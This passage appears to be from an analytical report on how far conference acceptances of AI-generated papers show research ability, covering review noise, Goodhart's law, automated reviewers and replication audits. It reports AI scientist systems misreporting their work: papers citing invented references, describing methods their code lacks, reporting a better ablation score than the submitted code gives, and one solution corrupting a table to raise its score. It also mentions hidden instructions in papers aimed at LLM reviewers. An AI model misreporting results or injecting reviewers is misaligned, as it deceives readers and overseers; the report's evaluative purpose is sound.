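- Telling a 70% system from a 20% one takes five or six decisions on average, if "telling" means reaching a likelihood ratio of 20.
- Telling 27% from 10% takes about 26 decisions if the system is the strong one and 34 if it is the weak one.
- Estimating a pass rate near 27% to within 10 percentage points takes about 76 decisions, and to within 5 points about 300.

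These numbers hold only if decisions are independent. Papers from one system often share a topic, a style and a typical mistake, so the true requirements are probably higher.

None of the 2025 announcements comes close to 26 decisions at one venue. The burden on reviewers is a good reason for that, since 76 papers with three reviews each, at two to four hours a review, would take 450 to 900 hours of volunteers' time. But a developer can at least report a long series of its own tests. *ScientistTwo*, for example, reports 86 successes on 107 problems, which gives an interval of 72% to 87% for its success rate, though this rate doesn't measure acceptance.

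### When two committees judge the same paper

The decisions are themselves noisy, and NeurIPS has measured how noisy. The chairs who ran the 2014 experiment with two groups of reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the full result for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. One committee had accepted 43 papers and the other 44, so about half of each list was missing from the other. (This is lower than the 57% that Pineau and colleagues give for the same experiment.)

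The 2021 chairs repeated the exercise with 882 papers without telling reviewers about the duplication. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected.

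Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. When the chairs surveyed the senior reviewers involved, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In some other cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The experiment also has a flaw, because some authors focused on answering whichever set of reviewers liked the paper better.

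The 2021 figures allow a comparison between two hypothetical systems, one whose papers all resemble those a NeurIPS committee accepted and one whose papers all resemble those a committee rejected. A new committee would accept 49% of the first system's papers and 15% of the second's. One acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 3.3 in favor of the better system, although perfect reviewers would tell the two apart immediately. The 2014 figures give a ratio of 2.9.

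A developer who submits enough poor papers will probably get one accepted. With ten papers of the kind NeurIPS rejects, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 80%.

A forecaster shouldn't discount for review noise twice. Pass rates from real decisions, such as ICML's 27%, already include the effect of luck in reviewing. Noise matters when a forecaster infers the quality of the work from the pass rate, because it brings the pass rates of good and bad systems closer together.

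Because review is noisy, a paper rejected by one conference may be accepted by the next. A paper with a 15% chance each time has a 48% chance of at least one acceptance in four tries. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues. An announcement should therefore count earlier rejections of the same paper as attempts.

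A "spotlight" paper is only slightly better evidence of a system's ability than an ordinary acceptance. At the 2021 conference, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or highlighted slots and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in scores to personal opinion. They conclude that the 2014 reviewing identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. If they are right, an acceptance is better evidence that a system no longer writes bad papers than that it writes important ones.

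These figures are five years old and may be out of date. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates the disagreement at ICLR from 2017 to 2025 without using duplicate committees. It fits a statistical model to public scores to separate each paper's quality from reviewer noise, then simulates two committees for each paper. The estimate is 20% to 25%, with no robust trend over the nine years. It comes from one independent researcher, who calls the headline numbers exploratory. When tested against the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%, so the noise at ICLR may be somewhat higher than estimated. The NeurIPS experiments and Huang's estimate cover only main conferences, not the workshops where the 2025 systems did most of their publishing.

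### The bar in 2026

An acceptance rate depends on who else submits, and the pool of submissions is changing quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Raffel (2026) puts the 2026 total at around 40,000 in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, according to Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*.

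Acceptance rates have meanwhile stayed much the same. A programme chair of CVPR, the main computer vision conference, says that submissions have more than doubled in five years while the acceptance rate has stayed in the "low-to-mid 20% range" (Computer Vision Foundation, *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI*, 2026).

A conference's acceptance rate can stay the same while its standard for acceptance falls. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers and accepts the best 5,000. The next year it receives 40,000, made up of 20,000 papers of the same quality as before and 20,000 that are all weaker than the better half of the old pool. If the conference still accepts a quarter, it takes 10,000 papers, and a paper from the middle of the old pool now gets in. A company could then report the same "25% acceptance rate" for a noticeably easier test.

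The bar could also rise if researchers use AI to run more experiments and write more clearly. The totals don't show which has happened, and probably both have to some extent. A forecaster comparing a 2025 acceptance with a 2026 one should at least not assume that the 27% means the same thing in both years.

Some evidence on what the new submissions contain comes from the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track required authors to write the text themselves apart from light editing, and the chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. NeurIPS (2026) reports that 273 of 969 papers, or 28.2%, got the maximum score, meaning that the detector flagged every stretch of 250 to 350 words. The share was 8.2% in the 2025 track. The chairs rejected 178 papers without review and required evidence of the authors'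 own work for another 123.

The 28.2% of papers with the maximum score were not necessarily written entirely by AI, and only 2.2% got that score when the chairs used shorter stretches of about 100 words. The track may also attract more AI writing than most. In the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, 2.1% of a sample of 2026 submissions got the maximum score on the usual setting. But the share of papers there with at least half of their text flagged rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in one year, which is hard to explain without a large change in how people write. The detector seems sound on the control, where it flagged none of 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT.

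These figures are based only on the text of papers. A researcher who spent months on experiments and had a chatbot write them up would get a high score, while an AI scientist system whose paper a person rewrote could get a low one. The figures therefore show that AI is now a normal part of the pool, but provide little evidence of how many papers come from systems that ran the research.

Reviews have changed as well. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a Pangram scan of 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, which classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. With nearly four reviews per paper, about three papers in five would have received at least one AI-generated review if these were distributed at random. To catch reviewers who broke its rules, ICML hid instructions in papers telling language models to use telltale phrases. Semafor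 reports that this caught about 2% of authors, and ICML rejected their own submissions.

An acceptance may partly reflect the biases of language models used as reviewers. In a test that Verma led, four of six OpenAI models accepted almost all of 137 papers from a conference that had accepted under a quarter. If automated reviews treat good and bad papers alike, the pass rates of strong and weak systems move closer together and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

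### Nobody can date the first acceptance

Forecasting questions often ask when something will first happen. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) call their workshop paper the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review, but Autoscience says its own acceptances came earlier. Neither claim rules out an even earlier acceptance that was never disclosed.

Many AI-generated papers may have been accepted without being identified as such. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that journals and conferences usually lack tools to detect AI-generated work reliably. ICLR uses detectors only to choose papers to examine more closely, and acts only when a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. Raffel writes that reputable conferences have already accepted papers produced by elaborate research systems. He declines to link to the systems,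 which makes the claim hard to check, though he has no obvious reason to make it up.

If one in a thousand submissions to ICML 2026, or 24 papers, came from undisclosed AI scientist systems, and each had the weak system's 10% chance of acceptance, the probability that ICML accepted at least one would be about 92%. If the share were one in a hundred, the expected number of acceptances would be about 24.

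The first announced acceptance gives only the latest possible date for the first actual acceptance. A graduate student with no reason to tell anyone could have had an AI-written paper accepted months earlier. The date of an announcement also depends on when a company wanted publicity and thought disclosure was safe, so a trend fitted to such dates partly reflects those decisions.

An announcement can change a forecast less when the forecaster already expected it. Someone who thinks there is a 92% chance that the programme includes an AI-generated paper can move only to 100% on learning of one.

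### A first success and the models that follow

Lu and colleagues concede that getting one of three papers accepted at a workshop is a modest result. But they argue that in machine learning, once something begins to work, scale and better models can make it surprisingly good within a few years. They conclude that people should judge the system by its probable trajectory.

A first success can change a forecast a great deal if the forecaster had thought success nearly impossible. Suppose one system's workshop papers are accepted 20% of the time and another's 1% of the time. The probability that exactly one of three submissions is accepted is 0.38 for the first system and 0.03 for the second, a ratio of 13. Anyone who believed in early 2025 that software could essentially never write an acceptable workshop paper had good reason to change their mind.

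But a first success shows only that something is possible. It leaves the rate very uncertain, with an interval of 6% to 79%, and doesn't show how fast the rate is rising. Estimating that speed requires at least two rates measured at different times.

Lu and colleagues have evidence of a trend that doesn't depend on the acceptance. They ran their system with successive language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and had their automated reviewer score the resulting papers. Scores rose with the model's release date, which explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Each point on the chart is an average of only three or six papers, and the automated reviewer rated the average paper from the newest models close to borderline for a workshop. The trend would look the same if the human reviewers had rejected all three submissions, so a forecaster who already uses it learns nothing more about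 the speed of progress from the acceptance.

The optimists have been right about the direction of progress. In June 2026 Raffel wrote that coding agents "readily churn out workshop-quality papers", after trying it himself with a few seed papers, a generic outline of the research process and a few hours on a GPU machine. His report is informal, but it describes current agents, whereas Sakana's success in 2025 came from models that newer ones have since replaced.

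To measure progress by acceptances, a developer would have to repeat the experiment with the same number of papers, chosen by the same rule, and count every result. If 6 of 30 papers were accepted one year and 15 of 30 the next, luck alone would be unlikely to explain the increase, though a change in the acceptance standard might explain part of it.

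## Checking whether a paper was optimised for reviewer approval

The likelihood ratios above assume that systems doing better research get more papers accepted. This assumption is less reliable when a developer optimises a system for reviewer approval, because acceptances can then rise faster than research quality.

Optimising a paper for reviewer approval is a case of Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart first stated in 1975 about monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail to track its target.

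The regressional form arises because every score depends partly on luck. If a developer submits the highest-scored of ten drafts, that draft is probably good, but its score probably also overstates its quality.

In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. A human paper with many experiments is usually careful, since each experiment takes somebody days or weeks. Google's ScientistTwo produced a paper with 9 figures and 12 tables, but software can add a table overnight, so the number of tables is weaker evidence of care.

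The causal form arises when quality and the measure have a common cause. Careful researchers tend to write frank sections on limitations, but telling a language model to add such a section does not make its experiments more careful.

In the adversarial form, people learn how the measure works and exploit it. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-2025 scandal over researchers who had hidden instructions in their papers telling language models to write favourable reviews. Only this form requires bad intent, since a developer can run into the others while honestly trying to produce better papers.

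### The best of ten drafts

A small model shows how much luck selection lets in. Suppose a review score is the sum of two parts:

score = quality + noise

If quality and luck are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because variances add. The best-scored of ten drafts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. Quality accounts for half of the variance in scores, so on average about 1.1 of that 2.2 is higher quality and the other 1.1 is luck.

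| Drafts to choose from | Score of the best-scored draft | Its quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Choosing the highest-scoring draft helps, since a draft with a quality of 1.1 is better than about 86% of what the system writes. But the gap between the chosen draft's score and its quality grows with the number of drafts, and the luck in that score doesn't carry over to the next reviewer. If someone who had no part in the choice reviews the highest-scoring of ten drafts, the expected score is 1.1.

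Reviewers also respond to presentation, so the model needs a third term:

score = quality + polish + noise

Polish here means whatever pleases reviewers without making the findings truer or more useful, such as attractive figures or a confident tone. If polish varies as much as the other two parts, the best of ten drafts has a higher score than before (2.7) but lower quality (0.9).

Choosing among drafts is only a mild form of optimisation because it is limited to what the system happened to write, whereas revision can increase polish directly. Suppose a venue accepts papers that score at least 1. A paper of average quality and polish would need luck to get in, and would succeed 16% of the time. If revisions add 2 points of polish, the same research gets in 84% of the time. A paper with 2 extra points of quality and no extra polish would have the same chance, so the acceptance decision doesn't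 show whether quality or polish improved.

Polish also lowers the likelihood ratio. At the earlier main-track acceptance rates of 27% for the strong system and 10% for the weak one, one acceptance from one submission gave a ratio of 2.7. If polish raises the weak system's rate to 20% and leaves the strong system's unchanged, the ratio falls to about 1.4. If polish raises both systems' scores by the same amount, the strong system's rate rises to 43% and the ratio falls to 2.2.

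### Where optimisation enters

The most direct way for a system to optimise a paper for reviewer approval is to include an automated reviewer. *ScientistTwo* describes one such loop. After the software has run its experiments and drafted a paper, an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, one component plans extra experiments to address the criticisms, another runs them, and a third revises the paper's claims, tables and figures. ScholarPeer then scores the new version, and the cycle repeats until the score reaches 8 or the system reaches its limit on rounds. A separate component then judges whether the paper meets the standard of a top venue. If it doesn't, the software changes the research idea and repeats much of the process.

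Much of this is what a good supervisor would ask for. In one case, the system's method for making a language model forget chosen training data scored 0.897 on the main benchmark, against 0.705 for the human researchers' method. The final check still judged the paper insufficient. The system then found a variant that scored 0.916, so the reviewer's criticism led to a better result as well as a different text. But the same loop rewards any change that raises the reviewer's score, whether or not it improves the research.

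The AI Scientist uses its automated reviewer more loosely, to grade finished papers. Its developers also use those grades to compare versions of the system, so the reviewer's preferences can influence which version they keep. Other parts of the software work on presentation. Yamada and colleagues write that the system uses feedback from the image-reading model to refine the "content and aesthetics of the figures". According to Lu and colleagues, the writing instructions differ by workshop, and those for the workshop on negative results give guidance for each section.

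The second route is selection among drafts. Sakana AI had people choose its three workshop submissions. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another Google system, reports how much selection raised review scores. The system ran three times on each of five tasks, and ScholarPeer scored all 15 papers, giving an average of 4.5 out of 10. Counting only the strongest run on each task raised the average to 6.6 and the share of papers ScholarPeer accepted from 6 in 15 to 4 in 5. On one task the three runs scored 1, 3 and 8. Some of the gain is surely real, but ScholarPeer both identified the strongest runs and supplied their scores, so the figures don't show how much of it was luck.

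A developer can also train a model on reviews. Lu and colleagues note that ICLR is the only main machine learning conference to release all its decisions, including rejections, which makes it a convenient source of examples. CycleResearcher, a system from 2024, was trained to write papers using rewards from a second model that imitated reviewers. This kind of optimisation is the hardest for an outsider to see, because it changes the model's weights and the system may then run without a review loop. It doesn't guarantee approval from other reviewers, though. *ScientistTwo* reports that ScholarPeer gave six public papers from CycleResearcher the lowest possible score, 1 out of 10. CycleResearcher used much weaker models than current ones, which probably explains most of the result.

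### How accurate Sakana's automated reviewer is

Lu and colleagues built their reviewer on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and compared its decisions on past ICLR submissions with the conference's.

Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random decisions score about 50%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which may have been in o4-mini's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025, which could not have been. The team compared this with the NeurIPS 2021 experiment with duplicate committees, in which one committee matched the other's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%. They conclude that the software performs on a par with human reviewers.

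The averages do match, but the errors run in opposite directions.

| Reviewer | Accepts papers that the conference rejected | Rejects papers that the conference accepted | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The automated reviewer is lenient, whereas the human committee was strict, and leniency is the worse fault for someone who wants to know whether a paper is good enough. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 83% of those ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, against about 3 for a second human committee. If a main track accepts 27% of submissions, it would accept only about 37% of the papers that the automated reviewer approves.

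This reviewer's rejections are a useful warning, but its approval is only weak evidence in a paper's favour. It rejected 48% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and 17% of those that ICLR had accepted, so it was 2.8 times as likely to reject a paper that the conference had rejected as one that the conference had accepted.

Lu and colleagues also report that the software beats human reviewers on F1 (0.62 against 0.49), a measure that combines how many of the accepted papers a reviewer finds with how often its acceptances are right. F1 depends heavily on how many acceptable papers the sample contains, and the human score comes from a different set of papers, as they acknowledge. Random decisions on their own sample scored 0.47, almost as high as the human score, so the comparison means little.

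A larger problem is that the team measured the reviewer's accuracy on conference submissions, presumably nearly all written by people, and then applied it to papers by The AI Scientist. Among human authors, good prose and sound experiments tend to go together, but a language model writes fluently whether or not its experiments worked. This mismatch is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

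### Do better models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues take the rise in scores with newer models as evidence that The AI Scientist's papers are getting better, but the scores come from this reviewer. They could be rising because the research is better, because the writing is better and the research unchanged, or because newer models produce text closer to what o4-mini rates highly.

Another of the team's tests favours the first explanation. When they kept the models the same and let the system run more experiments for each paper, the scores rose again. The prose should be about as fluent with thirty experimental attempts as with five, so the extra points probably came from the experiments. However, longer runs also produce more plots and datasets, and a reviewer may score a paper higher just for including them.

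*ScientistOne*, by contrast, shows that automated review scores can vary widely even when the research results barely differ. Meng and colleagues tested five systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five tasks. The systems found solutions of similar quality, but their average review scores ranged from 1.9 to 4.5. The developers attribute the gap to how the systems write the paper and check its claims after finding a solution.

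A cleaner test would have one model write up the experiments of all the others, to keep the prose constant, or have experts score old and new papers without knowing which was which. The claim is probably right about the direction, because newer models also do better on coding and research tasks that involve no reviewer. The slope is less reliable because it measures approval by one lenient piece of software, so it is not a sound basis for predicting when AI-generated papers will meet the standard of a main conference.

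### Clear papers with weak methods

Meng and colleagues' comparison shows how automated reviewers rate papers from current systems when no system has revised its papers using those reviewers' feedback. The five tasks came from computer systems research, such as placing language models on graphics processors or routing data cheaply between cloud providers. Each system wrote 15 papers. ScholarPeer rated them on a scale of 1 to 4 for soundness and clarity, and 1 to 10 overall.

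| System | Soundness | Clarity | Overall | Accepted, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoResearchClaw | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| DeepScientist | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| AI-Researcher | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2 |
| ScientistOne | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6 |

Every system's highest rating is for clarity, which ranges from 2.5 to 3.1, while soundness ranges from 1.1 to 2.3. The developers write that the papers "read well but do not withstand methodological scrutiny". The figure for AI Scientist-v2 may be unfair, because its default instructions are written for training neural networks and Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of them.

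The table also shows an encouraging result for automated reviewing. In this test, at least, ScholarPeer did not give high scores for fluent prose alone. Four of the systems have almost the same clarity scores but quite different overall scores, which follow soundness. ScholarPeer also rated the methods of all 75 papers poorly, even though it ran on the same model that had written them.

But it rated soundness from the text. Its most frequent complaints were that papers lacked comparisons with published methods and tested a stand-in instead of a full system. Readers can notice both problems in the text, just as they can notice a claim of "sub-millisecond latency" beside a table showing 7.9 milliseconds. They can't tell from the text alone that the code does something different from what the paper describes. A separate audit by Meng and colleagues found at least one paper with this problem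 from every system.

ScientistOne scored best partly because it checks each claim in a draft against the logs and deletes any that the evidence doesn't support. This checking also raises review scores, and readers should want this kind of optimisation.

### Accepted by software

*ScientistTwo* goes further by putting the reviewer inside the system. The system wrote papers on the 86 of its 107 problems where it had beaten the published result, and ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of them. The developers describe one paper as "accepted" under ICLR's review procedures and write that another's methods "earn acceptance from competitive peer review". These acceptances are all simulated decisions by an automated reviewer.

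To their credit, the developers also had the papers scored by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that had no part in the loop. It accepted 72.1%. They report what happened to both sets of scores as the revisions went on, for the 49 papers that started from ICML problems. Converted from percentages to papers, the results are:

| Stage | ScholarPeer (inside the loop): accepted | ScholarPeer: average score | Stanford reviewer (outside the loop): accepted | Stanford reviewer: average score |
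| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 23 of 49 | 5.2 | 24 of 49 | 5.6 |
| After one round of revision | 39 of 49 | 6.9 | 36 of 49 | 5.8 |
| After two rounds | 46 of 49 | 7.6 | 34 of 49 | 5.7 |

The first round looks like real improvement, since both reviewers accepted many more papers. In the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more and the Stanford reviewer two fewer. The drop of two may be chance, but the second round brought no gain with the Stanford reviewer, which was outside the loop. Over both rounds, ScholarPeer's average score rose by 2.4 points and the Stanford reviewer's by 0.1. The Stanford reviewer gives a narrower range of scores, so a point means more on its scale, but that explains only part of the gap.

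The two reviewers also disagree about whether the system's papers are better than the originals. On the ICML problems, ScholarPeer scored the system's papers above the originals (7.6 against 6.9), while the Stanford reviewer scored them below (5.7 against 6.1). The originals were all spotlights, which the conference had selected as among its best papers.

The developers claim that the system's papers score above the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. On the NeurIPS problems, the Stanford reviewer gave the system's papers an average of 5.6 and accepted papers an average of 5.5, which is a tie because individual papers vary by about 0.7. The averages also leave out the 21 problems on which the system failed. If those count as rejections, ScholarPeer accepted 79 of the system's 107 attempts and 79 of the 107 human originals, while the Stanford reviewer accepted 62 of the attempts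 and 94 of the originals. The originals had an advantage because they had already passed human review, but the developers chose that standard.

A second automated reviewer is not fully independent of the first either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in the points they raised 21.0% of the time, against 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. A paper revised to satisfy one AI reviewer is therefore more likely to satisfy another. The Stanford reviewer's 72.1% is probably too high an estimate of what human reviewers would accept, though nobody has tested this by submitting the papers.

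The developers had nine experienced human reviewers rate 33 of the papers. On average, the reviewers rated them level with human-written papers overall, slightly lower on method and higher on the breadth of the experiments. This is better evidence than any simulated acceptance, but its value depends on how the comparison was set up.

*MLReplicate* (2026) uses simulated acceptance more modestly, to choose which papers humans should review, without having to treat acceptance as a verdict on the research. It ran 37 papers from several AI research systems through the automated review process of a conference for AI scientists. The software accepted 10, although no system averaged more than 2 out of 4 on the review criteria. Three human reviewers then assessed each of the 10.

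### What automated reviewers miss

The usefulness of software that scores papers depends on how well it detects their flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all of their measures.

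Missing 29% of the errors is a serious gap, but human reviewers miss errors too, and Litvak didn't test any for comparison. He also didn't measure false alarms. The system that caught the most errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and he didn't check how many of the comments on other points were right. The result extends beyond psychology, though. Litvak cites a study of papers from eight fields in which the best configuration caught 71.6% of planted errors.

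Presentation also sways automated reviewers. In experiments on ICLR 2025 submissions, Wang and colleagues found that two automated reviewers favoured prestigious institutions, marked down cautious wording and gave way to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. The penalty for caution is the most worrying for AI scientist systems, because a loop that revises a paper until its score rises will tend to remove hedges, including those the evidence requires. *BadScientist* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported that automated reviewers gave accepting scores to papers with no real experiments behind them, sometimes after raising doubts about integrity in the same review.

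There is also good evidence in favour of AI reviewers. In the AAAI-26 pilot, authors and reviewers who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews on technical accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported.

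These findings are compatible because an automated reviewer can write useful comments without making reliable decisions. An author can ignore the wrong comments and act on the right ones, so software that finds most of a paper's problems is a great help. A forecaster who sees only a score cannot separate the reviewer's mistakes from its insights. The AAAI papers also had not been revised against the automated reviewer, and automated reviewers are most informative about such papers.

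### Human authors write for reviewers too

An obvious objection is that researchers have always optimised papers for reviewer approval. They add experiments that reviewers are likely to request, choose the most striking figure, and ask colleagues to review drafts before submission. Some resubmit a rejected paper until a committee accepts it. If none of this disqualifies human papers, it seems unfair to hold it against AI systems.

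Optimising for reviewer approval does not undermine the claim that a system can write an acceptable paper, because knowing what reviewers want is part of that skill.

For claims about research ability, the amount of optimisation matters relative to the human papers that set the standard. A 27% acceptance rate already reflects ordinary polish, because it describes a pool of authors who mostly had a few colleagues' comments and limited time. If a system's papers are more polished than those of human authors whose research is equally good, an acceptance overstates the quality of its research, as in the worked example. ScientistTwo can put every draft through several rounds of review and new experiments, at an average cost of $3,765 for a whole project, and other software could revise the text alone for far less.

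Authors also know things about their papers that reviewers do not. A human author who exaggerates usually knows what the exaggeration hides, and has a reputation to lose. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, observe that publishing assumes the author has already checked the work and answers for it, and that reviewers provide a second check. When software has optimised a paper and nobody has checked it, the reviewers are the first to do so. Gusev and Bernal Neira had AI agents work on problems in optimisation and physical science for a few weeks, and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months.

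The reply also leaves out the harm that optimising for reviewers has done to human papers. Reviewers' preference for positive results and large improvements has given researchers a reason not to publish failures. Software that learns from published papers and public reviews inherits this selective reporting and can do it faster.

### Signs to look for

A reader who has only the announcement and the paper can still check for several signs that a system optimised its papers for approval:

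- The system contains an automated reviewer and stops when a score reaches a target. ScientistTwo's target of 8 is an example.
- The announcement reports scores only from the reviewer that the system revised against. A reviewer from outside the loop should also have scored the papers, and a wide gap between the two sets of scores is a bad sign.
- The scores describe the best drafts. The average over all drafts shows what the system usually does, and a fresh review of the winner shows how much of its score was luck.
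- Clarity scores are much higher than soundness scores.
- The writing is more confident than the results. Meng and colleagues found that ScientistOne's rejected papers contained phrases such as "near-optimal", which are hard to check against a number, while its accepted papers made calibrated claims from the same data.
- The paper leaves out something that a sceptic would need, such as the number of runs, the reasons for excluding data or the way in which the main result was calculated. Automated reviewers are worst at noticing such gaps, so a loop built around one has little reason to fill them.
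- The developer trained the system on reviews from the venue that accepted the paper.

Some of these signs also appear in good papers, and a developer who reports them openly deserves more trust than one who doesn't mention them. The first draft is the most informative thing to request. If the final version has new experiments and the claims changed to fit them, the reviewer's comments improved the research. The score rose because of presentation if the results are the same and only the wording is stronger. Having three people review both drafts of one paper, without telling them which came first, would take 12 to 24 hours in total at the usual two to four hours a review.

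## Re-running and replicating the results

Checking whether a paper's results are real requires working with code and data. Reproducing a result means getting the reported numbers again from the authors' own code and data, while replicating it means getting the same finding with independent code, data or experiments. A result can be reproduced exactly and still fail to replicate, because rerunning code with a bug usually gives the same wrong number.

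The six checks below run from the cheapest to the most expensive, and a serious failure early on makes the later ones unnecessary.

| Check | What it catches that a reader of the PDF would miss | Work for one paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up every reference | Invented papers | Minutes of software time |
| Compare the described method with the code | Methods that the code does not contain, test answers that leak into training | Under an hour of software time, plus a person to confirm any problem |
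| Re-run the code for each reported number | Numbers that the code does not produce | Minutes to days, depending on the experiment |
| Repeat with new random seeds and well-tuned baselines | Gains that come from luck or from a weak competitor | Several times the original computing cost |
| Rebuild the method from the paper alone | Results that depend on something the paper leaves out | Days |
| Test on new data | Results that hold only on the original test set | Whatever it takes to get the data |

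### References and code

Software can check a paper's references against academic databases. Meng and colleagues checked every reference in the 75 papers from their comparison of five AI scientist systems, and the results depended heavily on how each system found its references. In DeepScientist's papers, 42 of 201 references did not exist, because the system wrote them from the language model's memory. The AI Scientist-v2 takes its references from search results, and none of its 159 were invented. But The AI Scientist-v2 did badly on the other checks, so a bibliography with no invented references is weak evidence that the research is sound.

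Looking up a paper's references also misses work it should have cited. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave Sakana's first system the idea of "e-fold cross-validation", a way to save energy when testing a model. The system wrote a paper on the idea without citing the existing work that uses exactly that term, although Semantic Scholar lists that work.

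Checking that the code matches the method takes more effort, because code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm (*AI for Auto-Research*, 2026). Meng and colleagues had a language model compare each paper's method section with its code several times and took the majority verdict. They counted only fundamental differences as mismatches. AutoResearchClaw did worst, with 3 of 15 papers matching. Its paper-writing component gets no information about how the solution works, so it makes up names and descriptions for the algorithm. Even Meng and colleagues' own system, ScientistOne, produced a paper describing "LLM-guided evolutionary search" for code that never called a language model.

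### Re-running the code

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, give a constructed example of what this check finds. A paper reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, but the script prints 0.64 and 0.36. The script leaves out a square root, so it prints the mean squared error but labels it as the root mean squared error. A reviewer who read only the paper would see a plausible table and no sign of the mismatch.

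Mismatches in real AI-generated papers are often more serious than a missing square root. Meng and colleagues re-ran the submitted solution for four of their five tasks and compared the result with the paper's headline score. They left out the fifth task because its score depends on hardware speed.

| System | Headline score matched | Code broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
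| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

In four of The AI Scientist-v2's seven mismatches, the paper reported the score of a different experiment from the one whose code it submitted, and the reported score was usually better. One paper claimed 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79, and the higher score came from an ablation. The system had given its writing component the results of every stage, and that component chose which ones to report.

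A re-run can fail even if the paper is right. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solutions crashed because the auditors ran them alone, without the helper files they needed. An auditor should record "could not run" separately from "ran and gave a different number", since only the second contradicts the paper.

A result can be reproducible and still come from bad research. One of AI-Researcher's solutions was supposed to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. It moved values from one column to another within each row, which raised the score but ruined the table. Anyone who re-ran the code would get the same high score. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two AI auditors inspected results whose numbers already matched the papers, and both rejected some as invalid. One rejected more than the other, so the judgement depends on the auditor.

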